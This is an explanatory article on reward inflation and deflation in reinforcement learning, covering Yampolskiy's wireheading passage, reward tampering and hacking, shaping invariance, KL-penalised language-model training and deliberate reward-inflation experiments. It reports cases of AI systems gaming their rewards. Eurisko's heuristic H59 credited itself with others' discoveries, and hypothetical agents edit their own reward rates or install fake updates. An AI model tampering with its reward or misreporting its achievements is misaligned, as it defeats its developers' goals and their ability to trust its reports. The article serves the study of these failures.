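# Reward inflation and deflation in AI systems and their effect on goal achievement

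## What it means to inflate or deflate a reward

Reward inflation occurs when an artificial intelligence system records more reward than its results merit. Reward deflation is the opposite error, in which the system records too little reward for a good result. Both terms belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs and to refine large language models. In 2014 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, applied both terms to programs that can rewrite their own code, because such programs could change how many points they receive for each action. The same mismatch also occurs in far simpler systems, including many that cannot change their own code.

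### A robot that earns points

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot with three dirty rooms to clean, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans. That point is the *reward*, the number a system receives after an action or a finished task. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the number. Here it takes a report about a room ("was dirty, now clean") and returns 1 or 0. The *policy* determines what the robot does in each situation. It could be a written rule such as "go to the nearest dirty room", but in most modern systems it is a trained neural network that gives each available action a probability.

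Rewards arrive over time, and the quantity that training tries to make large is their sum, the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, gamma, which is a little below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With gamma at 0.9, a robot that starts at once and cleans three rooms, one an hour, has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. If it idles for the first hour, discounting lowers the return to about 2.44.

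Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. A system that plans instead predicts the return of several courses of action and takes the one with the highest. In both cases, the designer's wishes affect behavior only as far as the reward function expresses them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for radio coverage but loses none for draining its battery, so it hovers near the users while the battery falls to a dangerous level.

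The theory normally assumes that the system, or *agent*, cannot tamper with how its reward is computed. The field's standard textbook, quoted in *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* (tarun360), says the computation "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". This is an idealisation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that a reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, and an agent that acts in the same world as that computer might find a way to reach it. Tampering could be possible even within a game. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable enough agent could use it to set its own score.

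### Yampolskiy's passage

Yampolskiy's paper lists ways a capable machine might obtain reward without doing its job, and one paragraph in that list is headed "Reward inflation and deflation". It starts from the fact that a system that can do several different things has to convert their rewards into a common unit before it can add them up and compare them. Economists have a similar device, the utility function, which puts a number on how desirable each outcome is. Self-Aware Systems' *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (2009) illustrates the need for one with a chess program that can also play checkers and must weigh one game against the other.

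In humans, Yampolskiy continues, evolution had to set the reward values, and survival depends on the balance between them. A person who valued satisfying hunger too highly would start chewing on their own arm. Most people therefore value an intact body well above relief from ordinary hunger, though starvation may change that. Similarly, if the robot earned 50 points for an hour on the charger and 1 for a clean room, it would spend its days on the charger.

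A system that can modify its source code can inflate its rewards by changing their values. If it used to get one point for a desirable action, it could award itself 10, 100, or 1,000,000 instead. Yampolskiy predicts that the program will eventually do no useful work and devote all its time to modifying reward weights. He also predicts that its overall behaviour will change unpredictably, because the edits shift the relative value of its actions. Whether either prediction holds depends on which numbers change and how the system chooses its actions.

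Every number in the paragraph goes up, even though the heading also mentions deflation. Deflation is only implied, because if the points for one action rise a hundredfold and the rest stay the same, the rest are worth less by comparison.

Yampolskiy credits the common unit and the hunger example to a 2011 comment by C. Welch on Suzanne Gildert's blog post "Pavlov's AI – What did it mean?". He cites no source for the part about self-editing programs or for the two predictions, and both appear to be his own. The paper's material reappeared a year later as the chapter "Wireheading, Addiction, and Mental Illness in Machines" in his book *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015).

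Earlier in the paper, Yampolskiy collects human cases of what he calls counterfeit utility. Forgers make money without producing the goods or services whose value it should measure. Some students bribe a teacher or break into the school's computer to get grades that should reflect what they have understood. Companies pay for glowing reviews of products they have not improved. In each case, people get the token without doing the productive work that would normally earn it.

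A program that raises its own reward ends up much like a forger, with plenty of tokens but no achievement behind them. It gets there differently, because a forger passes false notes without changing any prices, and a bought grade is a false report of what a student knows. A program that raises its reward from 1 point to 1,000,000 changes how many points the same result earns. The closest human comparison is an employee who uses the payroll software to raise their own salary.

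### The gap between two numbers

To cover all of these cases with one definition, it helps to separate two quantities that Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish. The *implemented reward* is the number the system actually records, and it can depend only on what the system observes. The *intended reward* is the number that the true state of the world would merit by the designer's own standard. Subtract the second from the first:

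gap = implemented reward − intended reward

A positive gap is reward inflation and a negative gap is reward deflation. If the robot records a point for a kitchen that is still filthy, the gap is 1 − 0 = +1. If it scrubs the kitchen but records no point because a greasy camera lens makes the floor look dirty, the gap is 0 − 1 = −1. *Reward Function Design*, an online primer, likewise counts both directions as failures of the reward function, which can give positive reward for behaviour the programmer did not want or negative reward for behaviour the programmer wanted.

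*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this by giving every situation the agent can be in a "corruption function", which takes the true reward and returns the observed one. In an ordinary room, the two are equal. But suppose a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, the function returns 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is. This is worse than a noisy sensor, because random errors that are as often too high as too low average out over many trials. The observed reward in the shower is too high every time, so a learning robot will drift towards it.

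Averages can also hide inflation and deflation, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Africa and Ting, who had language models grade their own answers, measure inflation as the mean self-grade minus the mean accuracy. This is a sensible summary when most errors are in the same direction. But if a robot records a point it didn't earn for the attic and fails to record one it earned for the bedroom, the average gap is zero even though both rewards are wrong.

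Subtracting the true reward from the observed reward is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. If one manufacturer's robot earns 1 point per room and another's earns 10, the second robot's 30 points for cleaning a three-room house are not inflated, because they represent the same work as the first robot's 3 points in different units. Everitt and Krakovna's group draw true and observed rewards from the same set of numbers between 0 and 1, and Africa and Ting put grades and accuracy on that same range. In Yampolskiy's scenario, the designer's standard sets the scale. If a clean room merits 1 point by that standard and the edited program records 10, the gap is +9. If the designer had instead switched to a ten-point scale and restated the standard to match, the recorded 10 would be correct and the gap would be zero.

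*Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in another sense, for a deliberate training technique in which engineers multiply new rewards by a factor that grows slowly during training. The paper calls the multiplied number the nominal reward and the original the real reward, and uses "deflation" for when the factor shrinks. Anyone who knows the factor can divide it out to recover the real reward.

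The agent generally cannot compute the gap between its observed and true reward. Everitt and Krakovna's group show this by taking any world with its true rewards and errors, replacing every true reward *r* with 1 − *r*, and adjusting the errors so that the agent observes the same numbers. A shower that is worthless in the first world is the best spot in the house in the second, and the robot cannot learn from experience which world it is in. If nothing limits the errors, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best policy for that world. Measuring the gap requires information from outside the reward, such as a person's inspection of the rooms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that engineers should log measures of the real task separately from the training reward.

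### Three ways for the number to go wrong

The recorded reward can differ from the intended reward for several reasons. Someone or something may alter the reward function. The function may be intact but receive a false report of what happened. Or the function may be unaltered and the report accurate, but the function rewards the wrong thing. If a cleaning robot is meant to receive 1 point for each room that started the day dirty and is now clean, each of these faults can make its recorded reward too high or too low.

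| Where the fault lies | What happens | Implemented | Intended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pay rates | The robot cleans the kitchen after editing its rate to 10 | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| Altered pay rates | The robot cleans the kitchen after a bad update cuts the rate to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| False report | The robot holds a photograph of a clean floor before its camera | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| False report | The robot cleans the kitchen, but grease on the lens looks like dirt | 0 | 1 | −1 |
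| Wrong rule | The robot tips out a bin in a clean room and sweeps up | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong rule | The robot cleans a room that the rule leaves out | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The bin example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which warns that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make messes to clean. It also describes a robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and shuts its eyes, which is the simplest kind of false report. The Next Web (2021) describes another wrong rule, in which a robot is rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses and pours the fluid down the sink.

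*Reward tampering* covers altered pay rates and false reports when the agent's own actions cause them. Everitt and Hutter's group distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The first type includes interfering with updates, as when an agent writes its own "manufacturer's update" and installs a reward function stuck at the maximum. The group does not count gaming an unaltered rule as tampering. Rewards can also be inflated or deflated without any tampering by the agent. The grease got onto the lens by itself, and Yampolskiy raises the case of an enemy who reprograms a military robot from outside.

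*Reward hacking* is the broadest term and covers all three faults, as long as the agent gets a high implemented reward without achieving the intended goal. It can happen even when no reward is inflated. In one of Skalse and Howe's examples, all three rooms matter equally, but the owner rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns nothing, although the owner would prefer those two rooms clean. The attic's reward is fair, but the robot goes wrong because the rewards for the other rooms are too low.

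*Wireheading* is an older name for reward tampering. The idea goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward areas of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current with a lever. Yampolskiy recounts that the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and neglected food and water until they died early. The word came later, from science fiction. In Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, people plug a current into their own pleasure centres.

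Usage has been loose ever since. The Next Web calls the robot at the sink a case of wireheading, though its sensors and reward function are working exactly as built. Skalse and Howe's group doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between tampering and gaming, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering, and an agent that tampered anyway would then be exploiting a gap in the rule. The distinction is still useful in practice because, as Africa and Ting point out, the two problems need different fixes. A rule that rewards the wrong thing needs to be replaced with a better one, but if an agent can tamper with its own reward, rewording the rule won't help, and the agent needs a different design that puts the reward out of its reach.

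## Which changes to reward values change the best behaviour

The best policy for a system is the one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events. A gap between recorded and intended reward changes the best behaviour only if it gives a different policy the highest expected return. Some small gaps are enough to do this, even though some very large ones never do.

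### Multiplying every reward

Suppose an edit multiplies every reward by the same positive number, *c*. The return becomes

cr₀ + γcr₁ + γ²cr₂ + … = c(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

so every policy now has *c* times its old return. If one policy's return was higher than another's, it still is, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number keeps its direction. The same goes for expected returns, since an average of numbers multiplied by *c* is *c* times the old average. The whole ranking survives, including the policy at the top. At a million points a room, the cleaning robot's returns of 2.71 for starting at once and 2.44 for idling first become 2,710,000 and 2,440,000, and it should still start at once.

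Multiplying all rewards by the same factor preserves the best policy only if the factor is positive. Multiplying by zero makes all policies equally good, and multiplying by a negative number makes the worst policy the best. Lee and colleagues state the same result for their deliberately inflated rewards, excluding factors that make rewards zero or change their sign.

Yampolskiy predicts that a program which raises its own rewards will shift the relative value of its actions. This doesn't happen if the program multiplies every reward by the same number, because an action that was worth three times as much as another still is.

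His claim does hold when only some reward values increase, and his example may be such a case. He imagines the program raising the points for "every desirable action", which could leave its penalties unchanged. Suppose a robot can either clean three rooms carefully or rush through four and break a vase. Each room earns 1 point and breaking the vase loses 5, so careful work scores 3 and rushing scores 4 − 5 = −1. If each room earns 10 points and the penalty stays at 5, rushing wins by 35 to 30. If the penalty also rises tenfold, careful work wins again, by 30 to −10.

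Anyone who knows the reward values can predict how the robot will behave. Rushing becomes better than careful work once a room is worth more than 5 points, and below that, careful work remains the best choice. Yampolskiy's further prediction that the behaviour will be unpredictable is more plausible for an observer who doesn't know which values the program has edited.

An increase can also be selective when the same rule applies to every reward. Suppose an edit squares every reward, so that bigger rewards remain bigger and zero remains zero. A robot with time for either one job worth 3 points or two jobs worth 2 points each should do the two jobs, for 4 points. After squaring, the single job is worth 9 points and the two jobs together are worth 8, so the robot should do the single job. Keeping individual rewards in order therefore doesn't guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same,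 because the return is the sum of the rewards.

A factor that grows over time has a similar effect, since it favours later rewards. If gamma is 0.9 and the factor rises by 10% a step, the effective discount is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. An agent choosing between 5 points now and 7 points four steps later should take the 5 at the original discount, because the 7 is worth only about 4.6. At 0.99 the 7 is worth about 6.7, so it should wait. The rates Lee and colleagues discuss are far too small for this to matter within an ordinary run. In one of their examples, rewards grow by 2% over 100,000 steps.

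### Eurisko's selective edits

Yampolskiy gives two historical examples of a machine interfering with its own standards, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. Eurisko searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields from set theory to chip design, and it could modify its own rules. It designed the fleet that won a 1981 tournament of the war game Traveller (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). Each concept had a numerical rating, called its Worth, of up to 1000. The energy gun's Worth started at 500 and justifiably fell to 100 after simulated battles showed how easily armour could stop it.

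Lenat used to leave Eurisko running overnight and, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, recalls that he often found it "dead" the next morning. Eurisko had modified its rules for judging results so that they gave "making no errors at all" as much value as "making productive new discoveries", and it could then meet its new goal by doing nothing.

An invented example shows why such an edit favours idleness, although Eurisko did not add up points by the hour. Suppose a discovery is worth 10 points and an hour without errors is worth 1. If an hour of work produces a discovery one time in four and is free of errors half the time, it earns 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 points on average. An idle hour has no errors, so it earns 1. If the edit raises the error-free hour to 10 points and leaves discoveries at 10, work earns 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 and idling earns 10. If the edit had multiplied both values by ten, work would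 have stayed ahead by 30 to 10.

In the second case, a heuristic credited itself with discoveries it had not made. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, which quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat could not see why, so he monitored it and found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

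H59 falsified the record of who had done the work without changing the standard for a good conjecture. The inflation was still selective, because it raised one rule's Worth relative to all the others. Doubling every rule's Worth would not have changed the ranking.

Lenat reports that the cheat was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have modified any safeguard written there. He eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. He also describes a case of deflation, in which one machine-made heuristic classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and marked them for elimination, but was itself among the first that Eurisko eliminated.

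### Adding the same amount to every step

Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best if all policies run for the same number of steps. Over 100 steps, an extra 3 points per step adds 300 to every policy's return, so the differences between policies stay the same.

The same is true of tasks that never end. With discounting, an extra *k* per step adds k + γk + γ²k + …, or k/(1 − γ), to the return, whatever the agent does. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this common amount can get, using a process that moves through three states, A, B and C, and earns 3 points each time it leaves A. The average reward is 1 point per step. With γ at 0.9, the expected returns from the three states are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. With γ at 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The returns are all close to a shared offset, which is 10 in the first case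 and 100 in the second. Only the small differences between them affect which action is best, although a large offset can make those differences harder to learn.

Adding a fixed amount to the reward for every step can change the best behaviour when the agent controls how long the task lasts. Consider a robot in a maze, with no discounting and a limit of 100 steps. It can walk to the exit in 4 steps and earn 10 points. It can step into a hole, which ends the episode after 1 step and earns nothing. Or it can enter a loop of corridor it can't leave and circle there until time runs out. The table shows the return from each choice for different fixed amounts.

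| Added per step | Exit, 4 steps | Hole, 1 step | Loop, 100 steps | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Exit |
| −1 | 6 | −1 | −100 | Exit |
| −4 | −6 | −4 | −400 | Hole |
| +3 | 22 | 3 | 300 | Loop |

A penalty of 1 point per step discourages dawdling, which is usually why designers add one. With a penalty of 4 points per step, the robot loses more on the walk to the exit than the exit gives it, so it does best by ending the episode as quickly as it can. With a bonus of 3 points per step, it does best by never finishing. (If it could leave the loop, it would do better still by circling for 96 steps and then walking to the exit, for 310 points.) The exit is the best choice only when the amount added per step is between about −3.3 and +0.1, so even a small bonus is enough to keep the robot circling.

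Multiplying every reward in the −1 row by 4 would not have caused this problem. Each step would give −4, but the exit would give 40, so finishing would still be better, with a total of 24 against −4. The −4 row fails because it increases the step penalty without increasing the exit reward.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a finished episode as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of zero at every step. A constant added to "every step" normally isn't added to those later zeros, so it changes the value of continuing relative to stopping. If the designer also added it to the steps left over after the exit or the hole, all three choices would receive it 100 times, and the exit would stay 10 points ahead at any value of the constant.

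### Bonuses that cancel out

A robot that earns no reward until it reaches an exit has little to learn from on the way, so designers often add bonuses for progress. These bonuses can backfire. In a 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known faults in such schemes to bonuses that lack a particular form. In the safe form, known as potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state *s* a number, its potential Φ(s), and sets the bonus for moving from *s* to a new state *s′* at

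bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a sufficiently higher potential, and it pays when it moves back. To see what happens along a whole path, add up the bonuses with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, once the second is multiplied out. The second and third brackets cancel in the same way over Φ(s₂), and so on down the path. After *N* steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the episode has ended, the first term is zero, because the rule gives every terminal state a potential of 0. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks that term towards zero. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

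In the maze, the four squares on the way to the exit can have potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 0 for the exit and the hole. Walking from the first square to the exit then earns bonuses of +1, +1, +1 and −4, for a total of −1. Stepping from the first square into the hole also earns −1. The returns for the exit and the hole fall from 10 and 0 to 9 and −1, so they are still 10 apart. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earns +1 and then −1, which adds up to zero.

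The formula also shows why adding a constant to the reward at every step is sometimes safe. If every state has the same potential, every bonus is the same, so the rewards in a never-ending task all shift by the same amount. In a task that ends, terminal states must have zero potential, so the potential can be the same everywhere only if it is zero.

These bonuses are an exception to the warning about selective inflation. If a designer multiplied them by 1,000 and left every other reward alone, they would still cancel, because multiplying all the potentials by 1,000 gives bonuses of the same form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that when a simulated humanoid robot learned to run, learning was less sensitive to the scale of potential-based bonuses than to the scale of ordinary ones, although the potential-based bonuses sped it up only marginally. According to the paper, most successful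 work in robotics has used ordinary bonuses, which are not guaranteed to cancel. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning methods, potential-based bonuses lead to the same updates as starting the agent with different initial guesses about how good its actions are, which makes the small gain in speed less surprising.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from positive scaling and potential-based bonuses, any change to the rewards may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the environment. The qualification matters, because a designer who does know the environment has much more freedom. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for a single known environment. A new reward function keeps the same set of best policies if, and only if, there is some way to assign a number Ψ(s) to every state so that

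expected [new reward + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s)

holds for every action, with equality for exactly the actions that were best before. Ψ(s) is then the highest return the agent can expect from *s* under the new rewards. The condition requires the old best actions to achieve it and all other actions to fall short.

Many selective edits leave the best behaviour unchanged. In the original maze, with nothing added per step, the designer could raise the reward for falling into the hole from 0 to 9 without changing the best choice, because the exit still gives 10. At 11, falling into the hole would become the best choice. A reward can therefore be badly inflated, as the previous section defines it, without affecting the best policy.

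### When a penalty stays the same size

Uniform scaling is harmless only if it reaches everything the system is trying to maximise. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a term that it would miss. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. A number called beta sets the weight of the penalty. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference, then average over the answers the new policy gives. Training then tries to maximise

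average reward − β × KL divergence

Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the answer with the highest reward. With it, the best policy spreads its probability over many answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Write π(y) for the new probability of answer *y*, π₀(y) for its reference probability and R(y) for its reward. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, which gives the same equation for every answer:

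R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The best policy thus multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same formula by rewriting the objective as a constant minus beta times the KL divergence from this target policy. A KL divergence is zero when two policies match and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

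Multiplying every reward by *c* while leaving beta unchanged turns the exponential into exp(cR(y)/β). Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, beta is 1, and the answers' rewards differ by 1 point. At the original scale, the odds in favour of the better answer are *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. When *c* is 5, they are *e*⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1. Between these two answers, the model's chance of giving the better one rises from 73% to 99.3%.

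Scaling rewards can even change which answer is more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the lower-reward answer 100 times as often as the higher-reward one. At the original scale, the trained model would choose the lower-reward answer about 97% of the time. If the rewards were five times as large, it would choose the higher-reward answer about 60% of the time. If the higher reward was a mistake, scaling would make the model much more likely to choose the wrong answer.

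This is consistent with the earlier proof, because multiplying beta by 5 as well would multiply the entire objective by 5 and leave the best policy unchanged. With beta fixed, multiplying every reward by 5 scales only part of the objective, just as raising the pay per room did when the fine for the vase stayed at 5. Adding a constant is safe here if every answer receives exactly one reward, since an extra 3 points multiplies all the exponentials by the same number, which the rescaling removes. In the maze, scaling was safe but adding a constant was not.

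The result extends beyond language models. Skalse and colleagues study agents that act over many steps and earn a fixed-weight bonus for keeping their choices varied. Potential-based shaping leaves such an agent's best policy unchanged, but positive scaling in general does not. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that this bonus is mathematically a KL penalty with a reference policy that makes every action equally likely. It also traces the exponential formula to statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory in the 2000s. Language model researchers largely rediscovered the formula. In the physics, beta corresponds to temperature, and scaling up all the rewards is equivalent to cooling the system, which concentrates it in its most favourable states.

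A developer can strengthen the effect of the reward without changing the rewards or beta. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses a method that periodically replaces the reference policy with the newly trained one. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R(y)/β) again, so if every round reaches its optimum, five rounds give exp(5R(y)/β). This is the same as making the rewards five times larger or, since only the ratio of reward to beta matters, dividing beta by five. In the paper's experiments, replacing the reference and lowering beta gave matching results on the reward used in training, but replacing the reference did significantly better on the true reward. The formula gives the best policy for a particular reward, beta and reference policy, but real training runs stop short of that policy, and the training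 method affects which policy they reach.

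## How rising and falling reward scales affect learning

An agent learns a policy by trial and error, and the size of its rewards affects how it learns. Most learning methods adjust the agent by an amount that depends on the latest reward, and many also keep estimates or records from earlier in training. If the reward scale changes during training, these are on a different scale from the new rewards. When every reward grows by the same factor, the best policy stays the same, but the agent may learn a different one.

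Q-learning, a standard method, shows how this can happen. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and α is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each correction goes. The quantity in brackets, called the *temporal-difference error* or TD error, is the gap between the latest evidence about the return and the old estimate.

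If every reward were ten times larger from the start, and the agent kept its estimates in a table that began at zero, its estimates would also be ten times larger and it would make the same choices. But suppose all rewards double after a cleaning robot has learned that the kitchen is worth 3 points and the hall 2. The next time it cleans the hall it receives 4 points, and after a few more visits its estimate for the hall passes 3. The hall then looks better than the kitchen until the robot cleans the kitchen again and receives 6 points.

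### Inflating rewards on purpose

Lee and colleagues raise the reward scale deliberately, to see whether this helps. Their agents learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which the training program repeatedly draws samples. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Before storing a reward, the program multiplies it by an inflation level, *I*, which depends on the number of steps so far, *g*. For a constant rate ρ per 100,000 steps,

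I(g) = (1 + ρ)^(g/100,000)

The program never revises a stored reward, so the buffer holds old rewards at old levels alongside new rewards at new ones.

Even small rates compound over a long run. A run of 3 million steps contains 30 periods of 100,000 steps, so at 2% inflation per period the final reward level is 1.02³⁰, or about 1.8, times the starting level. At 10% it is about 17 times the starting level, and at 2% deflation it is about 0.55 times.

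The first effect is that inflation gives recent rewards more weight in learning, and deflation gives them less. In the TD error, only *r* depends on the inflation level when the agent collected it. The other two terms are current estimates, which don't depend on the entry's age. If two entries have the same original reward and the agent collected one of them *d* steps later, the later reward affects the estimate (1 + ρ)^(d/100,000) times as much. The buffer in the 3-million-step runs held a million entries, so the newest rewards in a full buffer counted about 1.22 times as much as the oldest at 2%, and about 0.82 times as much at −2%. Entries with no reward are unaffected by this weighting. The derivation assumes that old and new entries cover roughly the same mix of situations, which is less accurate while an agent is improving quickly and reaching new places.

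The second effect is on the gradient, the list of how much to change each of a neural network's weights as it learns. As a network learns from inflated rewards, its estimates grow roughly in line with the average inflation level in the buffer. The gradient for those estimates is the TD error multiplied by the estimate's sensitivity to each weight. Both factors grow with the inflation level, so the gradient grows with the square of that level and becomes four times as large when the level doubles. For a separate network that chooses actions, only one factor depends on the reward scale, so the gradient grows in proportion to the level and doubles when it does.

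Larger gradients do not always produce larger updates, however. The main experiments used Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. This division should cancel most of a rise as slow as 2% per 100,000 steps.

### Results on games and simulated robots

Lee and colleagues scored every agent on the original rewards, so higher scores mean better performance at the task. They first trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on 30 Atari games for 10 million steps, with eight runs per condition. With 2% inflation, the mean human-normalised score rose from 219.5 to 244.8, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 100. The average score improved in 27 of the 30 games. The largest relative drop was in Private Eye, from 621 to 63, but the uninflated runs varied so much on that game that the drop may be due to chance.

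The second set of tests used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where agents learn to make simulated bodies run, swim or push objects. The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for keeping actions varied.

| Inflation per 100,000 steps | Reward multiplier after 3 million steps | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | 0.55 | 36.8 |
| 0% | 1 | 68.6 |
| 1% | 1.35 | 79.8 |
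| 2% | 1.81 | 81.3 |
| 3% | 2.43 | 71.5 |
| 5% | 4.32 | 71.5 |
| 10% | 17.4 | 46.6 |

The normalised score is calculated by setting the worst method on each task to 0 and the best to 100, then averaging over the tasks. This makes small differences look large. At 2% inflation, the actual return rose by about 16% on Walker2d and 17% on Swimmer, but by only 2% on HalfCheetah, and it fell by 9% on Ant. Results on Hopper were best at 10% inflation, the rate that gave the worst results on several other tasks.

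Two of the comparison methods help explain the gain. Raising the learning rate by 2% per 100,000 steps without changing the rewards scored 59.2, which is worse than changing nothing, so larger updates are unlikely to be the reason inflation helps. Replaying recent steps more often, by an amount chosen to match 2% inflation, scored 76.8, achieving about two-thirds of inflation's improvement. Giving more weight to recent steps therefore seems to account for much of the benefit on these tasks.

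Lee and colleagues also looked at *dormant neurons*, network units that always output zero and so contribute little to learning. On HalfCheetah, 40% of units were dormant by the end without inflation, compared with 33% at 10% inflation. But having fewer dormant units is not enough to explain the improvement, because 10% inflation performed badly overall, and three methods designed to keep networks adaptable reduced dormancy much further without consistently raising scores.

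An adaptive version called Fed, after the US central bank, adjusts the inflation rate during training. It compares the latest gradient size with a longer-running average, then computes

new rate = 2% − 0.2 × (ratio − 1) − 0.2 × (change in ratio)

If gradients stay 10% above their average, the ratio is 1.1 and the new rate is zero. The program adjusts the rate 12 times per 100,000 steps, each time moving only 17% of the way towards the new rate. On HalfCheetah, where gradients rose sharply early in training, Fed briefly deflated the rewards. Fed scored 92.8 on MuJoCo, the best of all the methods, and 247.2 on Atari, only slightly above fixed inflation.

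The benefit was weaker with TD3, an algorithm that has no bonus for varied actions. At 2% inflation, the final score on HalfCheetah rose only from 13,662 to 13,730, and the score on Ant fell from 6,540 to 6,207. Average performance over all of training rose slightly on seven of the eight tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that some of SAC's larger gain may come from an interaction between the reward scale and SAC's bonus for varied actions. This is plausible because scaling the rewards while the bonus stays fixed changes the best policy. SAC adjusted the weight of the bonus automatically in these runs, but such adjustment may not match changes in the rewards exactly.

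Inflation also makes the training record misleading. On HalfCheetah with 2% inflation, the nominal reward per episode climbed faster than the real reward throughout training. An agent that earns about 15,600 real points near the end records roughly 28,000. The nominal reward of an agent that had learned nothing in 3 million steps would still rise by about 80%. Deflation instead hides improvement. At −2%, an agent could improve by 80% with almost no change in its recorded reward.

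### An easy goal and a better one

To study recency without a neural network, Lee and colleagues trained agents that kept their estimates in a table. The agents played FrozenLake, in which they had to cross a slippery grid to a goal without falling into a hole. After training, they reached the goal in 48% of attempts without inflation and in 59% when rewards doubled every 100,000 steps. Over 2 million steps, that doubling multiplies rewards by about a million, the largest increase in Yampolskiy's example. The millionfold increase did not stop these agents from doing their task, though they had no control over the rate of inflation.

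A second map had one goal close to the start, with a reward of 0.25, and another that was harder to reach, with a reward of 1. A run counted as trapped if its final policy reached the lower-reward goal more often. Random actions, which let the agent discover new routes, fell from 100% to 1% of its choices over either the first 1 million steps or the full 2 million. Each condition had 32 runs.

| Inflation per 100,000 steps | Steps for 0.25 to grow to 1 | Trapped, shorter exploration | Trapped, longer exploration |
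|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 18.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 13.9 million | 15.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 2.8 million | 31.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 28.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 340,000 | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| 100% | 200,000 | 100% | 96.9% |

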